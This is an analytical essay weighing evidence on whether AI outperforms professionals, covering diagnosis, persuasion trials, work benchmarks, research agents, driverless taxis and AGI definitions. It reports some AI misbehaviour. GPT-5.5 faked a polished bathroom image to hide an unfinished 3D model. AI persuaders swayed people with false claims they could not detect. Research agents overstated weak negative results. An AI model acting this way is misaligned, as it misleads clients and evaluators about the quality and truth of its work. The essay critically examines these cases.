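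The emergency comparison used only two experienced physicians, so a 12-point lead over them is weak evidence about emergency doctors in general. Other parts of the study used a baseline of hundreds of physicians, but on written cases. Physicians also scored the answers, and an expert deciding whether a diagnosis is "very close" may favour one that is well explained. This could explain some of the lead, but I doubt it explains all of it.

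The preprint's evidence supports the claim that the model is better than physicians at diagnosing from a written record. This is narrower than the preprint's claim that the model is superhuman at general medical diagnosis. An emergency doctor normally sees the patient, so she can notice that he is grey and sweating, press on his abdomen or ask about something missing from the record. Giving the model and the doctor the same text is fair to both, but it takes away the doctor's other sources of information.

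*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes how AMIE, an AI system, took histories from patients who came to a primary care clinic with urgent concerns, and offered them possible diagnoses. Its lists of possible diagnoses and its treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors. AMIE worked by text chat and had no access to medical records.

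The AI's lead therefore shrinks as the tests get closer to practice, from 47 points on journal cases to about 12 on emergency records and roughly nothing with patients in a clinic. This can't all be attributed to realism, because the three studies used different systems, doctors and measures, and AMIE had less information than a doctor would. The clinic study also tested feasibility, and it concluded that larger comparisons are needed. AI has clearly beaten individual doctors on written cases, but the evidence from real patients does not yet show the same.

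Microsoft is now testing MAI-DxO with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to Qubit, patients will get their usual care, those who consent will also interact with the AI, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. If the researchers score the AI by how often it agrees with the doctors, it can at best match them. To find out whether it is better, they will need to know what each patient actually had.

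### AI against debaters and canvassers

Persuasion tests are meant to measure people's reactions. If a listener changes her mind, the persuader has succeeded, even if the argument was bad. So there is no answer key that could contain errors, but a win doesn't show whether the system was right.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Half of these conversations lasted at least 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had, and measured each effect against a control group who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

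| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

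The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Few of the human baselines described so far gave people such favourable conditions. Before their second attempt, the debaters practised against the AI, saw how their earlier conversations had gone and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could have been due to chance.

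No individual persuader did better than the AI either. The researchers estimated each person's effect separately, and the largest was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's. This is a stronger result than beating the human average, at least among the people tested.

Most of the advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slower AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and the number of claims closely tracked the amount of persuasion across groups.

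The AI is superhuman at persuading strangers by text chat when it can write at full speed, but it only matches coached debaters when it is slowed down. I think the full-speed result matters more in practice, since nobody running a campaign would slow the AI down. The slowed result is more informative about skill, because it suggests that the AI wins by saying more rather than by choosing better words.

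The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could barely tell when a partner was giving them false information. A tester who treated persuasiveness as a sign of good reasoning would reward some models for errors.

The fourth experiment measured donations of real money. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. On average, people who chatted with the AI gave 21.3p more than the control group, and those who chatted with a canvasser gave 6.6p more. The difference between the two was 14.7p, with a 95% interval from 11.3p to 18.1p.

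The claim that AI is "more than 3x" as effective comes from dividing the AI's 21.3p effect by the canvassers' 6.6p, which gives 3.2. This ratio is much less certain than the AI's 14.7p lead, because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5p to 11.6p. If the lead stayed at 14.7p, the ratio would be about 2.3 at the top of that range and nearly 11 at the bottom.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger (0.5 to 2.4). When the donors got another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no difference between those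 who had chatted with the AI and those who had chatted with a canvasser.

The paper is a preprint, so journal reviewers may not yet have vetted it. The researchers published their data and code, and registered their plans for the four experiments in advance, though not for the follow-up. But they released only 24 example conversations, so outsiders can't check how the factual claims were counted in the rest. The participants had signed up for paid online surveys, and people who avoid such surveys may be harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that a friend or family doctor has a relationship with the listener that the AI lacked. Canvassers usually work face to face, so typed conversations leave out much of their skill. Persuading someone to give up part of a £1 bonus is also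 very different from persuading them to set up a monthly donation.

The result was closer in *This House Debates AI* (2026), where a language model took part in Oxford-style debates against human experts, and five independent raters judged each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth out of 21 debaters by average score. It generally did better than people on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but no better on most questions of substance, including how convincing it was. The two studies used different measures, models and opponents, so they don't contradict each other. The debates also always had someone arguing the other side, while the people in Hackenburg's experiments had to come up with any objections themselves.

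## From test scores to paid work

AI's lead shrank as the medical tests came closer to a doctor's ordinary work. In every profession whose exam an AI has passed, there is a similar doubt about whether a good score shows that it can do the job. Psychologists treat this as a question of construct validity, or whether a test measures what people think it measures. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a dog taking an intelligence test designed for people. The dog scores zero, partly because it can't read, though dogs clearly have some intelligence.

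An AI's test score can be a poor guide to how well it would do a job. A bar exam, which lawyers must pass before they can practise, covers legal rules and how to apply them to short written problems. It doesn't test whether someone would notice that a client has left something out, or keep track of a deadline for eight months. Law firms can still use the result, because people who have got through law school have usually learned to do both. A language model can get the same score without having learned either, so its score is a guide to its legal work only if someone has checked that models with the tested skills also tend to have the untested ones.

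Burden argues that the point of evaluation is prediction. Universities use entrance exams because they expect students with good marks to do good work later, and they can check this against the records of past students. No such records exist for a new model, so the most direct solution is to test it on the work itself instead of an exam.

### GDPval, one task at a time

OpenAI built a benchmark called GDPval to do this for office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) began with the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of the American economy, and took from each the occupations with the highest total pay, provided at least 60% of the work was digital. This gave 44 occupations, from film editors to estate agents. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation.

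*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises a few of the tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price list and make sure it meets World Health Organization standards. In another, a government service representative has to answer an inquiry about a retirement savings plan. On average, a task takes a professional about seven hours.

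The graders are other professionals from the same occupation. They rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work after seeing the request and any files that came with it. One comparison takes over an hour. For the first results, each model did 220 of the tasks three times, and three people graded each attempt. The blinding was imperfect because Claude's work was often written in the first person and Grok's occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

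Claude Opus 4.1 did best in those results, from October 2025. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. The split matters because a model with 35% wins and 15% ties would reach 50% but still lose more often than it won. With 60% wins and 26% losses, GPT-5.2 Pro was well past parity with a single experienced professional on these tasks.

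Stronger models have appeared since, though a newer model isn't always better at this kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of the test, which compares models with each other rather than with people. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the chess formula, that gap would give Astra 44% of the points against Sol. Astra also took fewer turns per task, 24 compared with Sol's 45, so it may have stopped too early.

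Even in 2025, AI work that lost to a human's was often still usable. When other professionals reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of its work catastrophic, a label for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. They rated about another 26% unfit for use, and roughly half acceptable but weaker than the human version. In the remaining 23% of ratings, the reviewer preferred GPT-5's work.

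That last figure reflects how much the graders disagree. Two graders agree only 71% of the time. Random disagreement pulls scores towards 50%, because a grader who tossed a coin would give each side half the wins on average. It probably raised the models' scores in the first results, and it may hide part of later models' lead.

Every GDPval request also explains what to produce and where to find the information, and the AI can't ask questions or get comments on a draft. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the detail helps by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to look in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

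The benchmark excludes work that depends heavily on unwritten know-how, private personal data, proprietary software or conversations with other people. An account manager probably spends much of the week on such work. The 74% is therefore good evidence that AI can write the quote, but much weaker evidence that it could look after the client.

### The Remote Labor Index, whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on 240 whole projects. Freelancers had already done most of them for clients on the website Upwork. Each project has a brief, the client's files and the work that the freelancer delivered. In one, the client wants an engagement ring redrawn with a differently cut stone, as a 3D model and as realistic pictures in two colours of gold. In another, the client wants a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. The freelancer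 spent 60 hours on that project. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large jobs raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent in October 2025, a commercial product called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of all the AI work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One typical failure was a video that ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

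The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost all the work failed. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree on 95% of them. The researchers also audited every piece of AI work marked as a success, which is more reassuring.

By July 2026 the best rate had risen to 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved this rate, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives a slightly higher figure because it uses an earlier count, when evaluators had judged only 218 of the projects.

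Part of the rise comes from better harnesses. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. Newer agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the testers extended the time limit and installed more software, so those changes weren't enough without a better model.

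The rate doesn't measure the share of all freelance work that AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, where AI might do worse. They also left out work that evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming, where AI might do much better.

### Why the two scores are so far apart

In 2025, GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons on one test and completed 1.7% of the projects on the other, so the gap isn't due to comparing different models.

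| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals wrote them from experience | Mostly jobs that freelancers had sold |
| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Typical output | Text, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, drawings, video, audio |
| What the judges decide | Which piece of work is better | Whether a client would accept the AI's work |
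| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| Best in the first results (October 2025) | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best in later results | 74% (by February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

Task length alone probably doesn't explain the drop from 39% on GDPval to 2% on the freelance projects. The average freelance project takes a person about four times as long as the average GDPval task, and on GDPval the models' win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. But the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern among the freelance projects. Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with the hours a person needed, so it decided against calculating a time horizon. Models still fail at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, yet they finish other jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. With so few successes to compare, the Center could have missed a modest effect of length, but only a very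 large effect would explain the whole drop.

The type of file probably matters more. An agent can reread a paragraph it has written, but to check an animation it has to open the file in the right program and judge what it sees. In the GDPval study, GPT-5 visually inspected its work only 15% of the time until the researchers wrote instructions requiring such checks. With the new instructions, that share rose to 97% and its win rate rose by five points.

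AI judges have the same weakness. The Center for AI Safety built one and set its threshold to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. Only someone who opened the 3D model would have seen that the room was misshapen and unfinished.

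Neither test lets the AI ask for clarification, so that restriction alone can't explain the difference in scores. It may still hurt the AI more on the freelance projects, because it's harder to write down what sort of ring someone will like than what a quote should contain. The AI gets one attempt, whereas a jeweller can show the client a sketch before spending days on a model of the ring. The freelancers whose work sets the standard presumably had exchanges like that.

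The scoring rules differ too. On GDPval, a report with two mistakes can beat a professional's with three. But a client who ordered an eight-minute video won't pay for one that lacks its last minute, however good the rest is. If a project has 20 parts and an agent has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it will get the whole project right only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 95% per part, that rises to 36%. An agent with a low automation rate may therefore still get most of the work right, and a small improvement in the model can raise the rate sharply.

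Results on other benchmarks fit this explanation. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 73.1% with partial credit but 42.6% when only full passes count. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, agents do 50 professional tax assignments and pass only if they reach 95% on the marking scheme. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of its attempts, even though tax work rarely involves 3D modelling. That ranking includes only models, so it doesn't show how many accountants would pass.

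GDPval is sometimes the stricter test, because work that a client would accept still counts as a loss if the professional's is better. Measuring how much of the gap comes from the files and how much from the scoring would require grading the same projects under both rules.

### Two research papers, both rejected

Research is even less like an exam, because part of the job is deciding what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, before either paper was public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its running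 costs and further credit for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the study's 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

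The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own. But the agents tested those ideas on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked, dropped the ambitious ideas within ten hours, and reported negative results that the evidence was too weak to support. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents' tool for reviewing drafts never recommended acceptance, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

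A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own harness, ended much the same way. This time the agent spent too fast and used up the $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had done the work, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the same questions. Some of the researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. The original authors had spent months on their papers, so the result doesn't show that the agents did worse than a person would in six days. But the agents left money unspent, which suggests that more time wouldn't have helped much.

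The study is still a good example of the bar exam problem. This much technical skill in a human researcher would suggest some ability to tell a promising experiment from a pointless one, but in these agents it didn't. When Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, he supplied much of that judgement.

### More code, slightly more software

Most companies use AI alongside their staff, so another way to measure AI is by how much more the staff produce with it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. The figures below are for people who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

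| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% rise in commits therefore came with a 30% rise in releases. The researchers attribute the difference to weak links, the steps that people still carry out. Someone has to review the code, merge it and decide that the product is ready. The paper estimates the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, where zero would mean that more of one can't make up for a lack of the other at all. A simplified version of its model, with a single step and equal weights, shows what this implies:

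> output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of code, H is the human effort of reviewing and releasing it, and both start at 1. The power of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code, it would rise by only 26%.

The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four marketplaces studied. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data can't show which. The study also relies mostly on public code and leaves out software that companies write for themselves.

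Someone who thinks highly of AI can reply that releases depend on the workplace at least as much as on the model. If agents submit 100 changes a day and the team can review only 20, review limits the output, and it would limit brilliant human programmers in the same way. Patwardhan and colleagues make a similar point about electricity and computers, which took years or decades to spread because businesses had to change their procedures and governments had to change their rules. This is a fair objection to treating the 30% as a measure of how well AI programs.

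The reply doesn't work for the freelance projects or the research papers, because no queue delayed them and people rejected the work after looking at it. Review queues also depend partly on the model, because reviewers could approve more code in a day if it had fewer mistakes and needed less careful checking. Demirer and colleagues expect that if the bottleneck eases, more reliable code will be part of the reason. A company could measure the model's share of the delay by comparing how long reviewers spend on accepted changes written by people and by agents, without telling the reviewers which are which.

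## Whether one verdict can cover uneven abilities

AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same year that the best agent failed about five out of six freelance projects. People draw opposite conclusions from these mixed results. On 22 November 2026, two days after Alpöge announced the proof, Elon Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had unequivocally arrived. He welcomed readers to the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people and speeds up technological change. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not say which model he meant or give any evidence.

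Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, replied within hours. In a post that NDTV (2026) prints in full, he objected that there are still no cars that can drive themselves anywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours and Musk has billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an untrained eight-year-old can do, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

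Each man was talking about more than one system. Claude worked on the proof, while different software drives the taxis. Choosing the best machine for each task, like pooling every tax specialist's answers, can produce a superhuman collection even if no machine in it is good at more than one thing.

### How safely driverless taxis drive

LeCun's example combines three questions that have different answers: where a car can drive itself, how safely it drives, and how much training it needed.

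Engineers grade driving automation on a scale that ends at Level 5. A Level 4 car drives itself without supervision, but only under certain conditions, such as within a particular city. A Level 5 car could do so under all conditions. LeCun is right that no such car exists, as reported in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research institute of American car insurers.

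Waymo had more than 4,000 Level 4 taxis in 15 American cities by September 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. None of the cities in Waymo's safety figures gets much snow, and the figures cover only surface streets. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* reports that the company paused its freeway service in May to fix how the cars handle construction sites. A car can ask a human agent for information when a situation is unusual.

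The crash rates come from two sources, Waymo itself and a preprint by three researchers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo, no driver | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to the police (Teoh and colleagues, 2021–24) | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Any injury (Teoh and colleagues, 2021–24) | 0.28 | 1.49 |
| Any injury (Waymo, to June 2026) | 0.67 | 3.77 |
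| Serious injury or death (Waymo, to June 2026) | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Driverless-car companies had to report even the lightest scrape for most of this period, while about a third of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They kept 159, including the doubtful ones, which counts against the driverless cars. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no driver, and the researchers judged that the Waymo was not the main cause in 54 of them.

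Waymo's estimate of the injury crash rate for human drivers is much higher than the preprint's, partly because the company adds an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. The taxis' advantage is still similar in both sources, with 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the preprint and 82% fewer in Waymo's data. This similarity is reassuring, but the sources aren't fully independent, because the preprint relies on Waymo's mileage figures and both use crash reports that the company filed.

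About half of the crashed Waymos in the preprint were empty, which left fewer people to injure. But empty cars can't explain why the rate of crashes of all kinds was 68% lower. That rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 3% higher in Austin, though Waymo had just two crashes there.

Deaths are too rare to compare. Human drivers in the preprint's data were involved in one fatal crash for every 45 million miles, so they would have had about six fatal crashes over the 271 million miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a reliable result.

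The comparison group is everyone on those roads, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues point out that the cars are therefore being compared with how people actually drive, not how well they could. Waymo models a sober, attentive driver in some of its research, but it can't calculate that driver's crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. The evidence supports the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on city streets in places without much snow, but not that they are safer than a careful driver.

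The 17-year-old in LeCun's example is a much weaker driver to compare AI against. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Teenagers* reports that drivers aged 16 to 19 have just over three times the fatal crash rate of older drivers per mile driven. The institute also recommends at least 70 hours of supervised practice, compared with the 20 in LeCun's example, and no driving after 8 p.m. until new drivers have more experience. A cautious licensing system would therefore restrict where and when teenagers drive too, although a teenager caught in a snowstorm can usually still drive home.

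LeCun's point about training is stronger. One user replied on X that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. That is true in a sense, since a teenager who has never driven knows what a child chasing a ball is likely to do. But 17 years contain only about 100,000 waking hours. Even if all of them count as driving practice, a billion hours is 10,000 times as much. LeCun gave no source for his figure of billions of hours, but even if it is far too high, people still learn from much less experience.

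A passenger in a self-driving car needs to know how often it crashes, not how long it took to train. Someone who wants a machine that can pick up any new job cares about training time instead. Musk and LeCun could accept every number above and still disagree, because they haven't agreed on how much each of these abilities counts.

### One profile, six verdicts

The same thing happens with larger sets of tasks. Suppose an AI does five kinds of work, and we divide the amount of acceptable work it produces in an hour by the amount a skilled person produces. These ratios are invented:

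- proving theorems: 3
- writing code: 2
- translating: 1.2
- managing a project: 0.6
- repairing a house, with the best robot available: 0.1

A ratio above 1 means that the AI is ahead. To say whether it is ahead overall, we need a rule for combining the five, and common rules disagree:

| Rule | Result | Is the AI ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Best task | 3 | Yes, by far |
| Mean | 1.38 | Yes |
| Share of tasks won | 60% | Yes, on most tasks |
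| Geometric mean | 0.85 | No |
| Total time for a job with equal parts | 0.375 | No, by far |
| Worst task | 0.1 | No, by far |

Adding the five ratios and dividing by five gives a mean of 1.38, so by this measure the AI is 1.38 times as good as the person. But if we divide the person's output by the AI's instead, the ratios become 0.33, 0.5, 0.83, 1.67 and 10. Their mean is 2.67, so the same facts also make the person 2.67 times as good as the AI.

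The geometric mean avoids this contradiction. It multiplies the ratios together and takes the fifth root:

> (3 × 2 × 1.2 × 0.6 × 0.1)^(1/5) = 0.85

Being twice as good at one task now cancels out being half as good at another, and inverting the ratios gives 1.18, which is 1/0.85. But the rule is very sensitive to very low scores. An AI that couldn't repair a house at all would get zero overall, however good it was at everything else.

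The fifth rule suits a job that needs every kind of work. A person who takes one hour for each part finishes in five hours. The AI takes 20 minutes for the theorems, 30 for the code, 50 for the translation, 100 for the management and ten hours for the repairs, or 13 hours and 20 minutes in all. If the AI does the first three parts and the person then does the other two, the job takes three hours and 40 minutes. The same AI is therefore a poor replacement for this person but a good assistant.

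These rules all treat every part of the work as equally important, although people pay for far more house repairs than theorems. Suppose the five kinds of work, in the order listed, account for 5%, 15%, 10%, 40% and 30% of wages. The weighted mean is then 0.84, and the AI wins tasks worth 30% of wages. If theorems and code account for more of the wages, with shares of 20%, 30%, 20%, 20% and 10%, the weighted mean is 1.57 and the AI wins tasks worth 70%.

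Economic weights also change as machines improve. Nobody today would pay the accountant from the calculator example $1,000 for 500 multiplications, so multiplication has almost no weight in an economy with calculators. An AI that became superhuman at translation could lower the price of translation so far that its superhuman ability would carry little weight.

The result also depends on how the tester draws up the task list. If the tester splits house repair into plumbing, wiring and carpentry, each scored at 0.1, the share of tasks won falls from 60% to 43%. If the tester instead splits theorems into algebra, geometry and number theory, the share rises to 71%. Leaving out physical work raises the geometric mean from 0.85 to 1.44. Someone with a strong opinion about AI could therefore get almost any result from the same measurements.

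All six rules would lead to the same verdict if the AI were ahead on every task or behind on every task. The evidence fits neither case, since no person can beat Stockfish at chess and no AI could complete most of the freelance projects that people had sold.

### The rules inside published definitions

Each well-known definition of AGI contains a rule of this kind, though it may not spell the rule out.

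Morris and colleagues, whose grades run from Emerging to Superhuman, measure the share of tasks a system wins, where winning means reaching a chosen percentile of skilled adults. With this measure, nobody has to define "three times as good" at mathematics, and a spectacular result on one task can't make up for failure on another. If a ratio of 1 stands for the median skilled adult, the invented AI reaches the Competent grade on 60% of its tasks, which is probably too small a share for Morris and colleagues to call it general.

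*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as its standard. It divides thinking into ten abilities, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and gives each 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Those results date from October 2025 and do not show how newer models would score.

This is a mean with a ceiling, because no ability can earn more than its 10%. The same rule would cap the invented AI's first three ratios at 1 and give it (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.1)/5, or 74%, instead of the ordinary mean's 138%. The ceiling only partly stops brilliant mathematics from hiding a weakness. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories but lost only ten points for it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90% overall could still be crippled by amnesia.

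OpenAI's charter sets the standard at systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", so work is weighted by its economic value and the AI must be better at more than half of it. The systems must also be highly autonomous, which excludes an AI that works well only as an assistant. The invented AI above fails under the set of wages that gives it 30% and passes under the set that gives it 70%.

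Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was less exact about AGI when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. He told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*, a sceptical newspaper-style column. When they questioned him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, though he thought it did. Unlike the charter's definition, a spiritual concept provides no test that a system could fail.

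LeCun and three other researchers propose an alternative in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They would measure how fast a system learns new tasks instead of how many it can already do. Their goal is a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They argue that the list of possible skills is endless, so testers who check them one by one will never finish. OpenAI's definition has this fault because the list of valuable work keeps growing.

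LeCun's complaint about driving follows from this proposal. A car that needed enormous amounts of data to learn to drive would score low on a measure of learning speed, even if it drove 271 million miles with few crashes.

But judging AI by learning speed still requires a rule for combining results across tasks, since a program may learn a new board game in an afternoon and never learn to fold laundry. Goldfeder and colleagues ask for a system that can exceed humans at any task humans can do, so they judge it by its worst task, which is the strictest rule in the table. They leave open how to decide which tasks outside human reach are useful. To compare learning speeds fairly, they would also have to decide how much of a childhood, or of a model's earlier training, counts as practice. The user who mentioned the teenager's 17 years was asking about this.

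### The case that general AI is already here

The paper by Goldfeder and colleagues cites two articles that claim AGI, or human-level intelligence, has already arrived, one by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig in 2023 and one by Chen, Belkin and colleagues in *Nature* in 2026. The best argument for this view is that one very low score can't rule out general intelligence, because every human would score very low on something. A mathematician who can't drive, cook or speak French is still generally intelligent, and so is a paralysed person who can't do any physical work. Today's models write software, translate, diagnose from records and prove theorems, which is a wider range of skilled work than any one person can do.

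Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, called the Riemann proof "the absolute pinnacle of intellectual accomplishment" in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. He argued that the hardest problems in nearly every other field are easier, so a lack of intelligence can no longer be what holds AI back. He listed the remaining obstacles as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", according to Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'*. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns* reports that he also fears people will lose control of systems that improve themselves, and wants companies to do more about safety.

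A precedent supports Wang's view. He recalls that OpenAI's o3 began to excel at a school mathematics competition in December 2024, and that models became strong at programming and cybersecurity over the next two years, as researchers supplied the knowledge and tools those fields require. Models could improve in other fields in the same way.

He judges AI by its best task, though, and assumes that all problems can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty, so that a system that can solve the hardest can solve all the others. Results from 2026 are evidence against this assumption. Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two research papers but chose its experiments badly. In the freelance tests, the models failed at some jobs that a professional does quickly.

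No result could count against the claim that AI has enough intelligence if every failure were put down to a lack of know-how, as Wang could argue these were. The claim also loses most of its practical meaning, because a client whose engagement ring looks wrong doesn't care whether the AI lacked intelligence or know-how.

### The case that one low score rules it out

Those who judge AI by its worst task can make a good case from ordinary jobs, where a manager can rarely separate the tasks and give each to whoever does it best. The tasks depend on one another, and one done badly can ruin the rest. An assistant who writes excellent letters but forgets each morning what the client said the day before needs a colleague to remember for him. In the GitHub study, the steps people still carried out held back releases in the same way.

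People have gaps too, but they can usually close the ones that matter. The mathematician who can't drive could learn within a few months if she moved to the countryside. This ability to learn answers the argument that one low score would rule out every human, and it explains why LeCun emphasizes learning so much. A person's worst score today is a poor guide to what they could do next year, whereas a model's weakness may remain until its developers train a new version.

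Applied consistently, however, the rule implies that humans aren't general either, which Goldfeder and colleagues accept. They argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by comparison with other people, since a fairly simple program plays far better. In their view, humans look general because people draw up the list of tasks and leave out most of what they can't do.

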